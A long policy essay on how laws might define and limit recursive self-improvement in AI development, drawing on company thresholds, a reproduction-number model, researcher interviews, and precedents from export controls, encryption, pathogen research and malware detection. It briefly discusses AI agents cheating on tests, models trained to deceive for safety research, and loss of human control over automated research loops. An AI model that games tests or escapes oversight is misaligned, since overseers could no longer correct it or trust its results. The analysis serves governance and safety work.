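AI companies have tried to avoid these classifications by measuring how much AI accelerates their research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern about "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", and notes that several other companies have policies on the same risk. Companies revise these policies often. In versions from 2025, three of them included the following thresholds, which would trigger stronger precautions:

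| Company | Threshold in 2025 | Comparison period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one year | 2018 to early 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress, for example twice as fast | 2020 to 2024 |

AI progress at three times the previous rate would have crossed the speed thresholds set by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI's. OpenAI also had an alternative test, which a research agent would meet if it were better than any human scientist.

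Anthropic measured progress by "effective" computation, meaning the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in methods. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in a single year would be roughly 1,000-fold. Buying more chips also increases effective computation, so a company could have crossed that threshold without any help from AI. A law against recursive self-improvement would have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that makes research faster.

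The share of work that AI does is easier to report. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. The figure had been 1 per cent five months earlier.

That share doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work, done one task after another, and AI does 26 days' worth instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so it goes 1.35 times as fast. To reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold, AI would have to do 80 days' worth instantly. The true speed-up could be smaller if AI mostly does work that nobody would otherwise have done, or larger if it also helps people with the remaining tasks.

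Measuring how much AI speeds up work requires knowing how fast the same people would work without it. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is only of historical interest, but the developers' mistake still shows that a regulator should not rely on asking staff how much AI helps. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, some developers did not want to work without AI, which made the comparison less reliable. The speed of work without AI will be harder to measure at companies that depend more on it.

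Each company also judges its own results. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which several civil society groups signed during the UN General Assembly in September, objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". It asks governments to use those limits as the basis for one common threshold that outsiders can verify. A common threshold would fix the comparison period and the method of measurement. But it would still describe a company's progress over months, so an engineer could not use it to tell whether a particular run is allowed.

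### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the number of people each patient infects. If it is above one, the outbreak grows. Burtsev proposes a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a / σ

In this model, a measures how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Ability is measured by the cost of doing a fixed set of research tasks, so a system that does the same tasks at lower cost counts as an improvement.

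Suppose a is 1.6, σ is 1 and half of the benefit survives. Then R = 0.5 × 1.6 / 1 = 0.8. If the company improves its testing and deployment so that three-quarters survives, R rises to 0.75 × 1.6 / 1 = 1.2, even though the AI itself is no better than before.

Now suppose that a lucky discovery puts the company slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If research is fast compared with the time needed to build a successor, each development cycle multiplies this lead by about R:

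| Cycles after the discovery | Lead if R = 0.8 | Lead if R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |

At 0.8 the discovery still helps, but its effect fades, while at 1.2 the effect grows with every generation, which is roughly what people fear from RSI.

The growth need not continue, because progress may get harder. In one version of Burtsev's model, research has a limit that it can approach but not pass, and R is proportional to the remaining distance. A company whose R started at 1.2 would fall below 1 after covering a sixth of the distance to the limit. A new kind of AI might then move the limit and restart the growth.

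The model partly supports Becker's proposed delay. When R is 1.2, a lead grows by 44 per cent a year if a cycle takes six months, and by 20 per cent if it takes a year. Making companies wait would therefore slow the growth, but it would not by itself bring R below 1. In the basic model, more chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R.

R would be a bad way to define an offence, though. No training-run log contains it, because it depends on what happens to an improvement over several generations and on how hard research is becoming. Burtsev acknowledges that current tests measure parts of the feedback but not how much a better AI speeds up later development.

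Whether R exceeds 1 may depend on more than one company. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries, through published papers, shared software and employees who change jobs. For the pair, R is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If they shared less and the 0.5 fell to 0.1, R would be 0.8. Neither company could tell from its own records whether R for the industry had exceeded 1, and a criminal court could hardly convict one of them for what the other had published.

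Burtsev's model also raises a problem for a power that officials can use only after finding that progress is accelerating. A large budget can produce rapid progress while R is below 1, and when R first rises above 1, the effect is small and looks like ordinary progress. Officials who waited for visible acceleration might therefore act too late, or act against a company that was merely spending a lot. They would do better to estimate how much of the improvement in each of several generations of models came from AI. Those estimates could help them set a cap, where a mistake would do less harm than in a trial.

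### What researchers said about red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. Nearly all favoured measures to increase transparency.

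The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the numbers do not show what AI researchers in general believe. The objections raised in the interviews are more useful. A forecaster at a non-profit group described the drafter's problem most clearly, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A score on a particular test is concrete, but an AI could pass the test without being able to improve itself, or fail it and still be able to. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear much better, but nobody knows how to measure it.

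Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One noted that even improving a compiler might count as self-improvement, and some thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a limit could stop useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A researcher at a frontier company expected the industry to pass some feared milestones and find that they were "not that big of a deal". A former employee of a frontier company viewed fixed rules more favorably and described a red line as the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy.

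Some of the sceptics wanted mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Most participants (17) expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced research abilities for their own use, out of the public's sight, and reports would help with this problem. But people who fear a rapid loss of control want a law that would prevent it, which reports alone would not do.

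The transcripts also suggest why people keep having the same arguments about definitions. In 17 of the transcripts, the researcher worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. That danger exists even if employees approve every step. Other people mainly fear a process that runs with nobody in charge, which would be dangerous even if it were slow. People call both "recursive self-improvement", and a definition that fits one may fit the other badly.

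### Regulating particular configurations

One reply to the forecaster is to describe the arrangement that creates the danger, instead of an ability or a rate of progress. Jackson, who leads work on RSI at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy organisation, asks which configurations of AI development need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to find risk thresholds that officials can act on and to plan how to tighten monitoring for systems that can modify their own behaviour. The work is at an early stage, and when the institute announced it, there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

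A definition of this type might cover any arrangement that meets four conditions:

1. An AI system can start training runs above a stated number of operations.
2. It can choose the code, data or settings for those runs.
3. A model that results from them can take over its work.
4. Nobody with the power to refuse has to approve the change of model.

Of the five kinds of work described earlier, only the unsupervised research loop necessarily meets all four conditions. Hyperparameter search does not put a new model in charge of the search. Model-written data and AI-written code are lawful as long as people decide which runs to start. The agent that rewrites its tools does not train any model.

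A developer could check these conditions before starting work, because they mostly concern permissions that its own engineers set. An inspector could read the same permissions and compare them with the logs. Nobody would have to show that the new model was better than the old one, or estimate what would have happened without AI. The conditions are also part of how people could lose control of AI development, so they are more likely than a test score to remain a good measure of that risk.

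They would do little to limit the speed of progress. A company could have a careful reviewer approve each new model and still progress faster than governments could respond. A legislature that was also worried about speed would need a separate limit, such as a minimum time between generations. The number of operations in the first condition would also need regular revision, for the same reasons as any other compute threshold.

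Because the definition requires all four conditions, a company could avoid it by changing just one, as Nvidia did with the 2022 chip rule. The easiest change would often be to give someone real power to refuse the next model. If the statute defined that power strictly enough that an employee who approves everything wouldn't count, a company that avoided the ban this way would be doing what the legislature wanted.

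## Write exceptions for legitimate uses

A laboratory might run an unsupervised research loop to find out how such loops go wrong. Its agents could use the same code and the same kind of chips as a reckless company's agents. A definition that describes only the technique has to cover both or neither. To ban only the company's loop, a drafter must add another fact, such as who is doing the work, why, or with whose permission. Laws often do this through exceptions, which can matter a great deal, as they do in computer security.

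### The control on intrusion software

The Arab Spring revealed that governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Britain and France responded by getting the Wassenaar Arrangement to control such products in 2013. Kevin Wolf, then the U.S. official in charge of export rules, told a U.S. House hearing in January 2016 that the intended targets included hacking software from Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France.

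A list of these products would soon have been out of date, so the drafters described what they called "intrusion software" by how it works. A program qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Somebody specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures.
2. It extracts data, alters data, or changes a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

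One such countermeasure is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory so that an attacker cannot easily find them. The definition excludes a few kinds of product, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

The control covered products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" (roughly, technical information) for developing it. It did not cover intrusion software itself because, Wolf explained, anybody with a phone might unknowingly be carrying some.

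Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that this language describes ordinary software engineering. They gave several examples:

- Detours, a Microsoft library, intercepts other programs' functions by rewriting them in memory. Programmers use it to repair and monitor software, and malware authors use it too.
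- BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the standard execution path of Windows.
- Hot-patching repairs a program while it is running. The patching tool has to find the parts that ASLR has moved, so in a literal sense it defeats ASLR.
- A complete debugger is exempt, but the component that interrupts another program might not be if somebody distributes it separately.

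BlackIce is one of the weaker examples. It clearly met part of the second condition, but its maker may not have designed it to escape detection or defeat a protection. Hot-patching is a better example because it has to get round ASLR to work. In either case, a small security firm would have needed a lawyer to find out whether its product was covered.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends out data it did not create without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. The original definition did not consider permission. Spyware and a backup program may both copy a person's files to a distant server, but only the backup program has permission. The proposal would not cover software that only destroys data, and an inspector could not tell from the code alone whether anyone had given permission.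 Bratus (2015) later argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that judging a technology by its intrinsic properties, apart from its uses, does not work for software in general.

### The American draft of 2015

Each member country puts Wassenaar controls into its own law. The US draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Almost the only exception was for exports to or on behalf of the US government. The draft expressly covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them.

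The government received almost 300 comments, which Wolf described as generally negative. At the hearing, the security company Symantec said it would need at least 1,000 new licences, when it currently needed fewer than a dozen. The software company VMware described a flaw found by a researcher in Poland whose employer was in the Netherlands. VMware staff in the United States and Canada coordinated the response, and a team in India wrote the fix. VMware said this would have required several licences, including some for conversations between colleagues in the same American office, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

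These were forecasts by companies that wanted the rule changed. VMware's example involved exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw. The control did not cover exploits themselves, but it did cover technical information for developing them, which researchers often send with the code. A State Department official pointed out that most other member countries had applied the control for more than a year without apparent controversy. Symantec replied that countries interpreted it so differently that the company was holding back a product in one of them while its lawyers worked out what to do.

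### What the exemptions fixed

The United States withdrew the draft. In March 2016 the commerce secretary announced a proposal to drop the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Other members did not agree that year, but in December 2017 they accepted three narrower changes:

- The control on products now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of operating it or communicating with it.
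- The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The exemption therefore depends on both the recipient and the purpose. The definition of intrusion software stayed just as broad, and Hinck noted that it might still include legitimate security tools used for other purposes.

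The US adopted the revised control through an interim rule, the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. It created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. For products related to intrusion software, an exporter applies it roughly as follows:

1. If the destination is under a US embargo or on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, the exception is not available.
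2. If the recipient is a government on a long list of countries, or is acting for one, the exporter usually needs a licence.
3. If the recipient is private but in a country on a shorter list, which includes China and Russia, the exporter needs a licence unless the recipient is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or a US company's subsidiary, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
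4. If the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the product on a computer system without its owner's authorization, the exception never applies.

VMware's bug report would no longer need a licence. The interim rule attracted only 12 comments. The final version in the Federal Register (2022) estimated that it would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year nationwide, far fewer than Symantec alone had expected under the 2015 draft. It put the cost at $2,520 a year, or about half an hour of work per application. One commenter called this a gross underestimate. The figure covers only the time spent on applications and leaves out the work of deciding whether one is needed, which is the work that a complicated exception increases most.

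Some security work still needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) give the example of a company that trains a Chinese or Russian partner's security staff with controlled tools. The training is exempt from licensing unless government officials from that country attend. Sharing controlled technology for general research does not count as vulnerability disclosure if the recipient is not responsible for fixing anything. Exporters may also have to find out whether a researcher abroad is working for a government, a burden the bureau accepted as necessary.

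The final rule also closed a gap between two exceptions. Exporters could have added encryption to an intrusion product and used the more lenient exception for encryption products, so the bureau added the ban on unauthorized use to that exception too. Somebody has to check each new exception against the existing ones.

These rules do not cover publicly available software. A researcher can therefore post a tool online for anyone to download, but may need a licence to send an unpublished tool to a single foreign official. This odd result comes partly from an earlier dispute about encryption.

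### Key lengths

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, which is a string of bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. For much of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

Any developer could apply this limit by counting bits. But key length measures how well a product keeps out intruders, and honest customers pay for that protection. With performance limits on computers, regulators could at least try to separate office machines from ones that could design weapons. Students could also soon break keys that had been short enough for an intelligence agency to break. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using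 idle workstations. The same machines would have needed about 26 years to find a 56-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and 40-bit encryption to most foreign customers. A committee of the National Research Council estimated in 1996 that US export controls were costing American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales. In 2015, after these rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened "export" encryption and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

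Officials first tried exceptions for trusted users. By the end of 1998, banks, insurers, medical organisations and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies could get strong encryption. The 2021 exception for intrusion products favours almost the same groups. In January 2000 the government relaxed the encryption rules much further. It let companies export products with keys of any length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review, and let people publish encryption source code if they notified the government.

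### Publishing a program and running it

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code (the text of a program as people write it) of an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department said he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In 2000 another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code.

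These rulings are narrower than people sometimes suggest. The first court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear Bernstein's case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding. The court in Junger's case sent it back to the lower court without striking anything down. It said the government may restrict code because of what it does, if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than necessary. In 2001 a third appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

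Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish programs. A law against training a model with more than a certain number of operations restricts what people run, so these rulings would do little to help a developer who broke it. Similarly, an American may publish instructions for distilling whisky at home but can go to prison for following them. Developers might argue that they train models to produce speech, and courts have not settled that question. But preventing a disaster is an interest unrelated to suppressing ideas.

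A ban on publishing training code or papers about more efficient training would be much harder to defend, especially if authors had to ask permission first. The case for protecting model weights is less clear. People publish them, but hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, and the court in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether its reasoning applied to code that only machines read.

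A US legislature therefore has more freedom to ban running a program than to ban publishing it. But a ban on running is harder to enforce once a developer has published the weights, because thousands of people may have copies. For such models, lawmakers would probably do better to regulate the original training.

### Defining an experiment by its expected result

Biologists have a similar problem with gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new properties. Virologists might make a virus more transmissible to learn which natural strains are most dangerous, and critics fear that the altered virus could escape. Since the techniques are common in biology, US policy has tried to identify dangerous experiments by their expected results.

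In October 2014 the US government paused funding for work that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review process for enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The process exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the health department had not made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

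That phrase is hard to apply because scientists do experiments when they don't know the result. Two competent virologists may disagree about whether a mutation will help a virus spread, and the experiment may be meant to find out. A narrow reading exempts nearly every experiment until something goes wrong, while a broad one covers any experiment whose result might be bad.

According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the policy that the White House issued in July 2026 bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. The policy appears to cover all pathogens instead of a particular list. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads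 slowly and is treatable.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and one of these supporters, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be either too lax or too strict. Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that restricting carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for an outbreak.

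An independent board will review proposals that might fall under the policy, so scientists can get an answer before starting. That makes the policy's vagueness more tolerable than it would be in a criminal law. The policy restricts only public money, and Congress would have to pass a law to restrict privately funded research. Private companies do most frontier AI training, so a similar funding rule would not cover the AI developers who matter most.

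### Four kinds of exception

| Exception | What an official checks | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user | The user's identity | A few known, trusted users | Trusted users may do dangerous work, and new ones wait outside |
| By purpose | Stated aims, and whether conduct fits them | The danger comes from bad intentions | Well-meaning people may cause the harm |
| By licence | The plan, before work starts | A few large projects | Many small or urgent ones |
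| "Specially designed" | How and why somebody developed the product | Products with one main use | General-purpose tools |

An exception for trusted users requires a way to recognise them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were eligible, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026). A later letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government soon agreed to lift the controls. In Nextgov's *US to lift export controls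 on key Anthropic models* (2026), the head of a security company complained that the controls had restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems.

Under US export rules, whether a product is "specially designed" depends mostly on its history rather than its purpose. The definition, in use since 2013, has two steps. The first covers a product if its development gave it the properties that the control describes. The second exempts some parts and software, for example if records from the time of development show that the developers meant them for both controlled and uncontrolled products. This definition suits a missile part that fits nothing else, but most AI research tools have many uses, so their developers could usually produce the records needed for an exemption.

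### When a laboratory says its experiments are safety research

Suppose a law bans unsupervised research loops but exempts safety research, and a laboratory has agents that start 300 training experiments a week. The laboratory says its agents are looking for ways to stop models from cheating on tests. A coding agent that cheats less is safer and also a better product, so the research may improve both safety and capability, even if everyone involved is honest.

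Safety research can also make AI more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, partly to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success. Some safety research also requires dangerous models, since a team that wants to detect deception may first train a model to deceive.

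"Specially designed" would not help here, because the laboratory's agents, chips and training code could all be used for something else. An exemption for named users would have to include the largest AI companies, because they do much of the safety research on the most capable models. Their agents could then do any other research too. Exempting only independent institutes would stop some safety research at the companies whose models most need it.

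An exemption based on purpose would require evidence of that purpose. If the agents always kept the model that scored highest at programming and never measured cheating, an inspector could reject the laboratory's account of its purpose. But an honest laboratory could pass this test and still speed up AI development. A cap on the share of computing used for self-improvement would also give companies a reason to classify less of their work as self-improvement. The invented company in the earlier example could reduce its share from 20 to 14 per cent by reclassifying half of its agent-designed experiments as safety research.

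Requiring a separate licence for each experiment in a laboratory that runs 300 experiments a week would repeat the mistake of the 2015 draft on intrusion software. A regulator could license a six-month programme instead. The application would state the question, what the agents may do, and the largest number of operations in any run and in total. If each experiment used at most 10²⁰ operations, 26 weeks of work would use no more than 7.8 × 10²³, a total that an inspector could check against logs. The licence could also require the laboratory to stop and report if a model turned out much more capable than the application had predicted.

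The exemption for vulnerability disclosure depends on who receives the information and what they will do with it. A law could likewise exempt small safety experiments from licensing as long as the laboratory isolated the resulting models, deleted them afterwards, and did not use them to train or replace any other model. The laboratory would need approval before putting a finding into its next product. An inspector could trace copies of the weights, but not an idea that an employee remembered or an agent wrote in its notes.

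This rule would delay some of the most useful safety research, which is meant to improve the next model. A company that found a way to stop its agents from cheating would have to keep using the old agents while it waited for permission, so the regulator should have a short deadline.

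## Learn from the record of malware signatures

Even a ban with carefully written exceptions needs someone to detect when a developer breaks it. Computer security companies have spent almost 40 years building software that recognises malicious programs, and independent laboratories have measured how well it works.

### How a signature works

Most antivirus products recognise known malware (malicious software) partly by signatures, which are stored patterns. Companies produce and use them in four steps:

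1. **Collect.** Somebody sends in a sample of the malware, often because it has already attacked a victim.
2. **Extract.** An analyst or an automated system finds a pattern that appears in the sample but not in harmless files. It may be a sequence of bytes, or a fingerprint calculated from the whole file.
3. **Distribute.** The company checks the pattern against a collection of harmless files and sends it to customers.
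4. **Scan.** The product searches each file on a customer's computer for the stored patterns and blocks any file that matches.

The product only checks whether a file contains a listed pattern, so Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus does not apply. Matching can also be very precise. A sequence of 16 bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance of finding a particular one in a million random bytes is about 3 × 10⁻³³. Real programs are not random and often share code, so companies still need to test signatures against harmless files. But a well-chosen signature seldom flags a harmless program, and when it matches, an analyst can point to the matching bytes.

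Somebody has to collect a sample of the malware before a signature can be written, so signatures don't protect the earliest victims. They may not protect later victims either. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, sent companies the malicious files that their products had missed in a September 2015 test. *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples*, its report on the results, found that after 100 days many of the companies detected all of the files they had been sent, but six detected only about 90 per cent.

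### Programs that change their appearance

Early viruses mostly made exact copies of themselves, so one signature could find every copy of a virus. By 1990 some virus writers had produced polymorphic viruses, whose copies look different but do the same thing. A signature taken from one copy may therefore miss the next. Virus Bulletin (2010), a magazine that tests antivirus products, used 2,500 copies of one polymorphic virus to test whether products could recognise it reliably, and a product that missed even one copy would have let the virus in.

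Criminals later automated the creation of variants, and the number of distinct malicious files grew much faster than the number of ideas behind them. The security company Symantec wrote about 1.6 million signatures in 2008, more than in all previous years combined. The German laboratory AV-TEST had 920 million Windows samples in its database in 2024 and 995 million in 2025. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company's systems found an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7 per cent more than in 2024. AV-TEST's *Malware* notes that many samples are active only briefly, so a signature for one exact file may be useless by the time customers receive it.

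Companies responded by writing broader signatures that match a whole family of programs. One of these blocked 705,396 files in the second half of 2025, more than any other signature listed in WatchGuard's *H2 2025 Internet Security Report* (2026). WatchGuard, which makes network security devices, says programs in this family often change their appearance. A broad signature can catch variants that nobody has collected, but it is also more likely to match something harmless.

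### Known malware and new malware

To measure how a product copes with new malware, testers can freeze its signatures on a certain date and then show it samples that appeared later. AV-Comparatives did this in February 2010 with 20 products. With up-to-date signatures, the products had detected between 81.8 and 99.6 per cent of 1,224,732 known samples, according to AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010). With frozen signatures, they detected between 11 and 63 per cent of 27,271 samples that appeared from 11 to 18 February, according to AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010). Five of the products show how much the results varied:

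| Product | Known samples detected | New samples detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| G DATA | 99.6% | 61% | 5 |
| PC Tools | 98.7% | 17% | 8 |
| K7 | 96.4% | 50% | 193 |
| Microsoft | 96.3% | 59% | 3 |
| Kingsoft | 81.8% | 11% | 67 |

PC Tools detected almost as many known samples as G DATA, but less than a third as many of the samples that were about a week newer. Detection generally fell on the newer samples, partly because products could consult their makers' online databases only in the test of known samples. The loss of that connection explains little of the drop for McAfee's product, which detected 98.9 per cent of known samples with it, 94.9 per cent without it, and 38 per cent of the new samples.

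Later tests produced better results. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), products detected between 47 and 95 per cent of 4,138 new variants before the malware ran. Companies were issuing updates faster by then, so the testers used samples from about one day instead of a week, which made the test easier. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), 12 products stopped between 47 and 99 per cent of 1,463 new samples. These products worked offline but could monitor the malware as it ran.

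The most recent large test is AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), which tried 20 products on 10,000 samples in March. On average, the products detected 91.2 per cent of samples offline and 96.8 per cent online. The testers then ran the samples each product had missed, and the average share of all samples stopped at any stage rose to 99.79 per cent, leaving about 21 successful attacks in 10,000. But the laboratory had stopped collecting samples a month before the test, and the products had their latest updates, so the result is better evidence about known malware than about new malware.

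Smaller tests can give even better results. *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025), from the Polish laboratory AVLab, reports that 15 products blocked an average of 100 per cent of 401 samples. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) reports the same average for 12 products and 334 samples. But a product that misses 21 samples in 10,000 would usually miss none or one in a set of 334, so these results do not show that any product catches all malware.

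Evidence from ordinary use comes from WatchGuard's customers, whose devices check files with signatures, a statistical classifier and an isolated test environment. The company calls malware "zero-day" if the signatures missed it but one of the other methods caught it.

| Period | Share of detected malware that signatures missed |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 53% |
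| Second quarter of 2025 | Over 76% |
| Second half of 2025 | 23% |

The 2024 figures come from Channel Insider's *WatchGuard Report Finds 94% Increase in Network Malware*, and the figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from WatchGuard (2025). None of these figures includes malware that all three methods missed. In its press release *Over 1500% Increase in New, Unique Malware Highlights Growing Security Complexity* (2026), WatchGuard used the 23 per cent to argue for "behavioral, AI-driven protection", which it sells. The full report adds that the share had been two-thirds in the first half of the year. A legislator who heard only one of these numbers could conclude that signatures were nearly useless or that they worked well, depending on which number it was.

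Signatures are now one of several layers of defence, but they still catch most of the malicious files that these devices block. In the second half of 2025, they caught 978 of the 1,260 blocked on an average device. One reason is that criminals keep using old methods. One of the most widespread threats in that period exploited a Microsoft Office flaw dating from 2017.

### False alarms

A product could detect all malware by blocking every file, so testers also count false alarms. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on the laboratory's collection of harmless files. *Details of False Alarms* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) explains that no complete collection of legitimate software exists, so the counts can rank products but cannot show how many false alarms they raise worldwide.

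Fifteen of the 20 products flagged the same harmless package, Thinkgrinder. These 15 results were not independent, although a court might find their agreement persuasive. Several products license their detection engine from another company, and these 15 used only eight engines. AV-Comparatives also complains that companies increasingly assume a file is malware because their competitors detect it. An AI regulator that consulted several detectors would need to know whether they had a common origin.

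Wrongly flagging one important file as malware can do more damage than a lot of malware does. In April 2010 a McAfee update wrongly identified a core Windows file as a virus, and thousands of computers, some of them in hospitals, crashed or restarted repeatedly.

### Malware that calls a language model

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported two malware families, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, that were the first it had seen use language models while running. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* explains that PromptSteal uses a model on an outside service to write its commands, which makes it harder to detect by searching for particular pieces of code. APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, used PromptSteal in Ukraine. PromptFlux could not break into systems by itself, and Google disabled the resources behind it.

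Google called malware that consults a model as it runs "still nascent". By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale", but that covers many activities besides this kind of malware. The March 2026 test shows no collapse in protection. However, its samples were common malware, so it would reveal little about a rare program aimed at a few targets. When malware depends on an outside model, the model's operator also has a chance to notice and refuse its requests.

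### What the other methods cost

A product can let a program start and watch for behaviour typical of malware, instead of looking for known code. In the 2012 test this raised PC Tools' score from 53 to 82 per cent and Bitdefender's from 82 to 97 per cent, but it added little in at least half the products. The program is also already running by the time the product reacts. AV-Comparatives saw some products warn without stopping anything, and others block one component while the rest kept running. In the 2015 test, Emsisoft's product blocked 777 of the 1,463 samples by itself and left the difficult decisions, on another 667, to the user, who presumably knew less about malware than Emsisoft did.

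A safer way to watch a program is to run it first in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage anything important. This takes time and computing power, and it shows only what the program does during that run. WatchGuard has seen attackers evade this kind of automated analysis.

A statistical classifier scores a file without running it. Its developers train it on many malicious and harmless files, and the security company chooses the score at which its product blocks a file. A stricter setting blocks more malware but also more harmless software. The classifier can detect malware that no analyst has seen, but its output often doesn't show why it flagged a file. Malwarebytes' product labelled some of its false alarms in the March 2026 test "MachineLearning/Anomalous". A software company that received this label would not know what to change, and a defendant could hardly answer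 it in court.

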